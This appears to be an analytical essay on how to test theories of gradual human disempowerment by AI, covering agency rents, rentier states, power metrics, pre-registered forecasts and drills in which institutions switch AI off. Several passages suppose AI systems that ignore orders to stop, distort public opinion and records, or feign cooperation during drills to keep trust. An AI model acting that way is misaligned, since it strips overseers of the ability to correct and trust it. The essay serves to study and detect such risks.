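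Economists have found that many things make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents. According to Hanson, greater intelligence is not one of them. Most economic models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict modest losses. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to run the kingdom, and doubts that more capable helpers would leave the child worse off. He thinks anyone who says AI is different has to make the case for it.

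Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that this literature doesn't transfer well to AI. Its models describe very specific arrangements, and a small change in the assumptions can change the result. The models also rarely include an employer who reasons less well than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched for a long time and asked specialists, but found only two papers that did. Most models also assume that courts will enforce contracts, which courts might be unable to do against very powerful AI systems.

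Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario needs unusually large agency rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough, because AI systems could accumulate them and later use them to gain influence, possibly through violent conflict. The economic literature covers how much agents can extract from their employers, but not what they do with it afterwards.

Christiano's answer changes what researchers should test. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of a society's wealth and increase it by 10% a year, while people's wealth grows by 2% a year. After about 61 years, the AI systems would own half of everything, even though people's wealth would have more than tripled. The scenario depends on whether AI systems can keep and reinvest what they gain. Researchers can investigate this now by looking at who legally controls the proceeds and whether a system retains anything after its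 operator switches it off.

Researchers can also test Hanson's claim directly. A reader's comment under his post cites a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents based on two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. The experiment shows that such conflicts occur, but not that they get worse as agents become more capable. A better test would give inexperienced overseers a series of increasingly capable agents, keep the monitoring the same, and measure how much the overseers ended up with. If Hanson is right, the overseers should end up with more as the agents improve. This experiment would be cheap, but it would last only weeks and its agents couldn't accumulate wealth, so it wouldn't test Christiano's later stage.

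Kulveit and colleagues rely on a different premise, that governments look after people partly because they need them. They point to rentier states, which earn most of their income from a resource such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to states that would be funded by taxes on AI. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The mistake matters because Saudi citizens, who have long received generous subsidies from a monarchy they cannot vote out, are closer to relative disempowerment than to destitution.

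Researchers can already use historical records for some tests of this premise, such as comparing how governments treated their citizens before and after discovering oil. Norway fits the premise poorly, because its democracy was well established before the discovery and has survived it. But Norway still taxes its workers, and every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so no country provides a test of what happens when a government needs nobody.

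Oil states also have human rulers, so evidence from them can show how rulers treat everyone else, but not whether AI would cause the rulers themselves to lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, but objects that Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect those few people to lose control too, provided their AI systems do what they want. It asks why a few dozen powerful people would compete so fiercely, or accept so much cultural change, that they gave up their own power.

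Jedlička denies that society would slide into catastrophe without mounting effective opposition. His historical examples include the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811–12) and the later Swing Riots against threshing machines. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development and strikes over AI in the creative industries.

These examples show that people resist, which both sides expect. Kulveit and colleagues allow for unrest but assume that AI would help security forces contain it. It would be more useful to know whether resistance changes what companies and governments do, but Jedlička's evidence on this is mixed. He grants that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

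Researchers could compare workplaces where employees have won limits on AI with similar ones where they haven't. If the limits survived for years, even when competitors had none, that would weaken the premise that competition defeats resistance. If employers abandoned them at the next round of bargaining, that would support it. Jedlička expects Europe, the United States and China to adopt AI in different ways, which would provide further comparisons. He concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. Because he sets no deadline for that revolt, years of weak resistance couldn't refute his own account.

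### A combination the benign rival makes improbable

Looking at two changes together can sometimes distinguish explanations that neither change would distinguish well alone, as the climate fingerprints did. For example, observers could track whether labour's share of income falls sharply over twenty years and whether governments become much less likely to do what most voters want. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the first change helps cause the second. If the benign explanation is right, workers who lost income would demand more from a government that still listened to them, so the two changes would seldom occur together. The probabilities in the table are invented.

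| What happens | Probability under the scenario | Probability under the benign rival | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Only labour's share falls | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Only responsiveness falls | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

An observer who looked at only one of the changes would get a likelihood ratio of 2.5 from seeing it. If the changes were unrelated under both hypotheses, seeing both would give 6.25. The ratio is 20 here because the changes are connected differently under the two hypotheses. If governments remain responsive, a fall in labour's share is evidence against the scenario, but an observer who tracked only labour's share would count it as evidence for the scenario.

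The observers have to choose the combination of indicators before they look at the data. Twenty indicators form 190 pairs, and if each pair had a 2% chance of worsening together by chance alone, about four would. The observers should also avoid combinations that a recession would produce, since correlated indicators can look like separate confirmations.

Labour's share is easy to find in official statistics, but human influence is much harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. For example, they would track AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, and use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. For many institutions, though, there is still nothing independent to check such measures against.

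Figures on how much people use AI can't show on their own whether people are losing power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily have lost power, because they might be getting more of what they wanted. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use AI in a particular job.

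Some researchers have tried to define power mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies how an AI adviser could erode a person's power, sets four requirements for a measure of power. The measure shouldn't depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have. It should measure steering rather than luck, have a meaningful zero and one, and support an index of how much power a person has lost.

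Existing measures fail some of these requirements. POWER averages how well someone could do across many possible goals, so it gives a high score to a person who gets everything they want even if their actions have no effect. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Someone with eight buttons that reliably lead to eight different outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one outcome out of eight. If all the buttons lead to the same outcome, they have zero. But the measure ignores whether the person wants any of the outcomes and whether they know what the buttons do. *A few quick thoughts* illustrates the second problem with a remote control for the universe whose buttons nobody has explained.

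Any index also involves a choice about whose influence matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence). It acknowledges that the score depends on value judgements about which forms of influence count, and that one number doesn't show how influence is divided among people. If a society went from broad democracy to rule by fifty people with obedient AI systems, one observer might report a collapse in human influence and another might report no change.

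How much control people have now is uncertain too. Davidmanheim, commenting on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), objected that "disempowerment" implies losing the control people have now, and that nobody has clearly defined that control. In a liberal democracy today, a majority that wanted a company to switch off a particular data centre couldn't reliably make it happen. If observers first measured this in 2040 and found that majorities often failed, they might blame AI for something that had always been true.

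Researchers can create some reference points themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people lose power in their everyday use of language models, describes teams of people and AI whose work systematically reflects different values from that of human-only teams. If the mixed teams were also more efficient, they could displace the human-only ones, and a growing share of important work would drift away from human values. Comparing the two kinds of team would show the drift, but only while enough human-only teams remained. The comparison also assumes that human-only teams express people's values well, which isn't always true.

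### Agreeing on a forecast in advance

Believers and sceptics can commit beforehand to what they will measure, the point at which their predictions diverge, what each side forecasts, and how each result would change their beliefs.

The numbers in this example are invented. The measure is how often a government does what its people clearly want. Pollsters list the policy changes that at least two thirds of the public support, and researchers calculate what share become law within four years. The figure starts at 40%. The divergence point is ten years after AI systems first do half of the country's office work. The defender of the scenario forecasts what the figure will be at that point if the scenario is true, and the sceptic forecasts what it will be if the benign rival is true.

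| Figure at the divergence point | Defender's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% or more | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 3.4% |
| From 25% up to 35% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 20.6% |
| Below 25% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 47.1% |

If the figure stays at 35% or more, the test shows no divergence, and the odds of the scenario fall by about two thirds. A believer who started at 50% should drop to 24%. After a second, independent test with the same forecasts and result, someone who started at 10% should be at about 1%. A defender can't dismiss the result by saying that influence disappeared in some less visible way, because the forecast already gives a 25% chance to versions of the scenario in which the figure stays at 35% or more.

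Sceptics also take a risk. If the figure dropped below 25%, someone who initially gave the scenario a 1% probability would have to raise it to 7.5%. They might still think the scenario improbable, but they would have to take it more seriously.

A defender whose forecast resembled the sceptic's would lose little if nothing diverged, but would also gain little from a drop, as with the mostly hidden version of the scenario.

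The two sides also have to agree on which events would cancel the test. Jedlička notes that a prediction can defeat itself by moving people to prevent what it predicts. If fear of gradual failure led the country to ban AI from government work, and the government then stayed responsive, the result would be little evidence of what would have happened without the ban. The list of cancelling events should be short and specific, because otherwise a defender of the prediction could use some new regulation to cancel the test after any disappointing result.

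Advance commitment has two main weaknesses. It can be slow, because in this example the answer arrives ten years after a condition that might itself be years away, and by then people might have lost the ability to act on it. Forecasters could use an earlier condition, such as AI doing half of the work in one ministry, but the hypotheses' predictions would probably differ less at that point. The result is also unreliable if the forecasts are poor, even if they were written down in advance.

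### Trying to take control back

An institution that has handed decisions to AI can test its ability to take them back by trying to resume some of them, just as a hospital learns more about its emergency generator by cutting the mains supply for an hour than by reading the fuel gauge. This tests something close to the central claim of the scenarios. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. An office that leaves all its decisions to AI but could resume the work next month does not meet that definition.

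Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide claims in all 100 of its offices. It picks ten offices at random, switches off the AI there for two weeks without warning, and tells staff to decide the claims themselves. The agency would learn whether the systems stopped when ordered to, and whether staff could still open the records they needed and still knew the rules. It couldn't learn any of this from figures showing that AI decides every claim.

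If staff in each office could decide only 400 claims a week, the test would delay 12,000 claims, or 6% of the agency's total for the fortnight, and some claimants might miss rent payments. The agency would also have to keep employing people who could do the work. Competing firms would find such tests harder to justify than a public agency would, because a rival that skipped them could charge less.

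Smaller tests can find some of the same problems. *A few quick thoughts* suggests sending human overseers cases they should flag and seeing whether they approve them anyway. This could expose people who rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions. A commenter on the post agreed that the test would catch many failures but thought it would focus on the expected ones. The test would also miss failures caused by the institution itself, as when staff notice an error but managers respond slowly or fear legal liability. *I started with a workplace question* similarly argues for testing whether people can still challenge AI outputs or finish tasks alone, instead of relying on what they report about themselves.

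Different failures in the drill would support different scenarios. If the AI systems kept deciding claims after being ordered to stop, and engineers had ruled out an ordinary fault, that would be strong evidence for something like Christiano's influence-seeking systems. If staff had forgotten the rules, the result would fit Kulveit and colleagues' account better. The same would be true if managers abandoned the drill because it cost too much, since that account allows for people who could reverse a step but choose not to. A two-week drill on a fixed budget can't show whether an institution would accept a year of higher costs.

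Success in a minor case is weak evidence about a major one. Suppose the agency has a 0.90 chance of passing its test if gradual failure is under way and a 0.98 chance if it isn't. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 and should barely reassure anyone, while failing has a ratio of 5. Now suppose a government tries to take back the whole national budget from AI systems, and its chances of success in the same two cases are 0.3 and 0.9. Success would have a ratio of 0.33. Institutions will usually prefer tests they expect to pass, so most of the results people see will be uninformative. Randomly selecting the decisions to test from a list that includes important ones would reduce this bias.

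Ten offices might also cope by borrowing staff from the other ninety, which would be impossible if all 100 lost their AI systems together. A larger test can be easier in one respect. A single bank that gave up AI would lose customers to competitors that kept it, but this would not happen if every bank gave it up at once. The agency could gradually increase the number of offices in its tests and see how quickly the delays grew, but it could not safely extend the results to a whole economy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no designed way of controlling its course. Tests of individual institutions would not show whether they could all change direction together, even if every institution passed.

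Repeated tests are more informative than a single pass. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that studies over time might detect small losses of control before the worst effects occur. The benefits agency could record how long its staff took to restore normal service without AI. If they needed three weeks in the first year, six in the second and twelve in the third, the agency would have passed every test. But if the time kept doubling, they would need about a year by the fifth year.

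### What distorted records would spoil

Committing to a forecast in advance does not protect against distorted records. In the worked example, AI systems might influence public opinion until people wanted the policies they were already getting, and the government would look as responsive as ever. Suppose the defender thinks that, if the scenario is true, distortion has a 30% chance of keeping the figure above 35%. The probability of seeing no divergence under the scenario then rises from 0.25 to about 0.48, so seeing none lowers a 10% belief in the scenario to 6.2% instead of 3.4%. The defender has to include this chance of distortion in the original forecast. Including it also means that a drop below 25% would raise the belief to 38% instead of 47%.

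A combination of changes is harder to fake if different organisations keep the records. Hiding both changes in the earlier table would require distorting the national accounts as well as the records of what voters wanted and what governments did, and separate errors in these records would probably not match. This protection disappears if one AI system compiles all the figures, or if people reward several systems for making the same figures look good.

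Tests of causes can remain useful in the late stages because many of them use evidence from before AI could affect it. The history of oil states is already on record, and researchers can still run experiments with agents they can check. But the results will become less relevant as AI systems change, and researchers may need AI to interpret later experiments.

Attempts to take back control depend least on metrics. If the AI is off and staff are deciding claims, they can see for themselves whether the work is getting done, although judging its quality may still require reliable records. The main danger is deception, because a well-behaved influence-seeking system would hand over control during a two-week drill to help it keep people's trust. It would lose much more by handing over the work permanently, so a lasting reversal is a better test.
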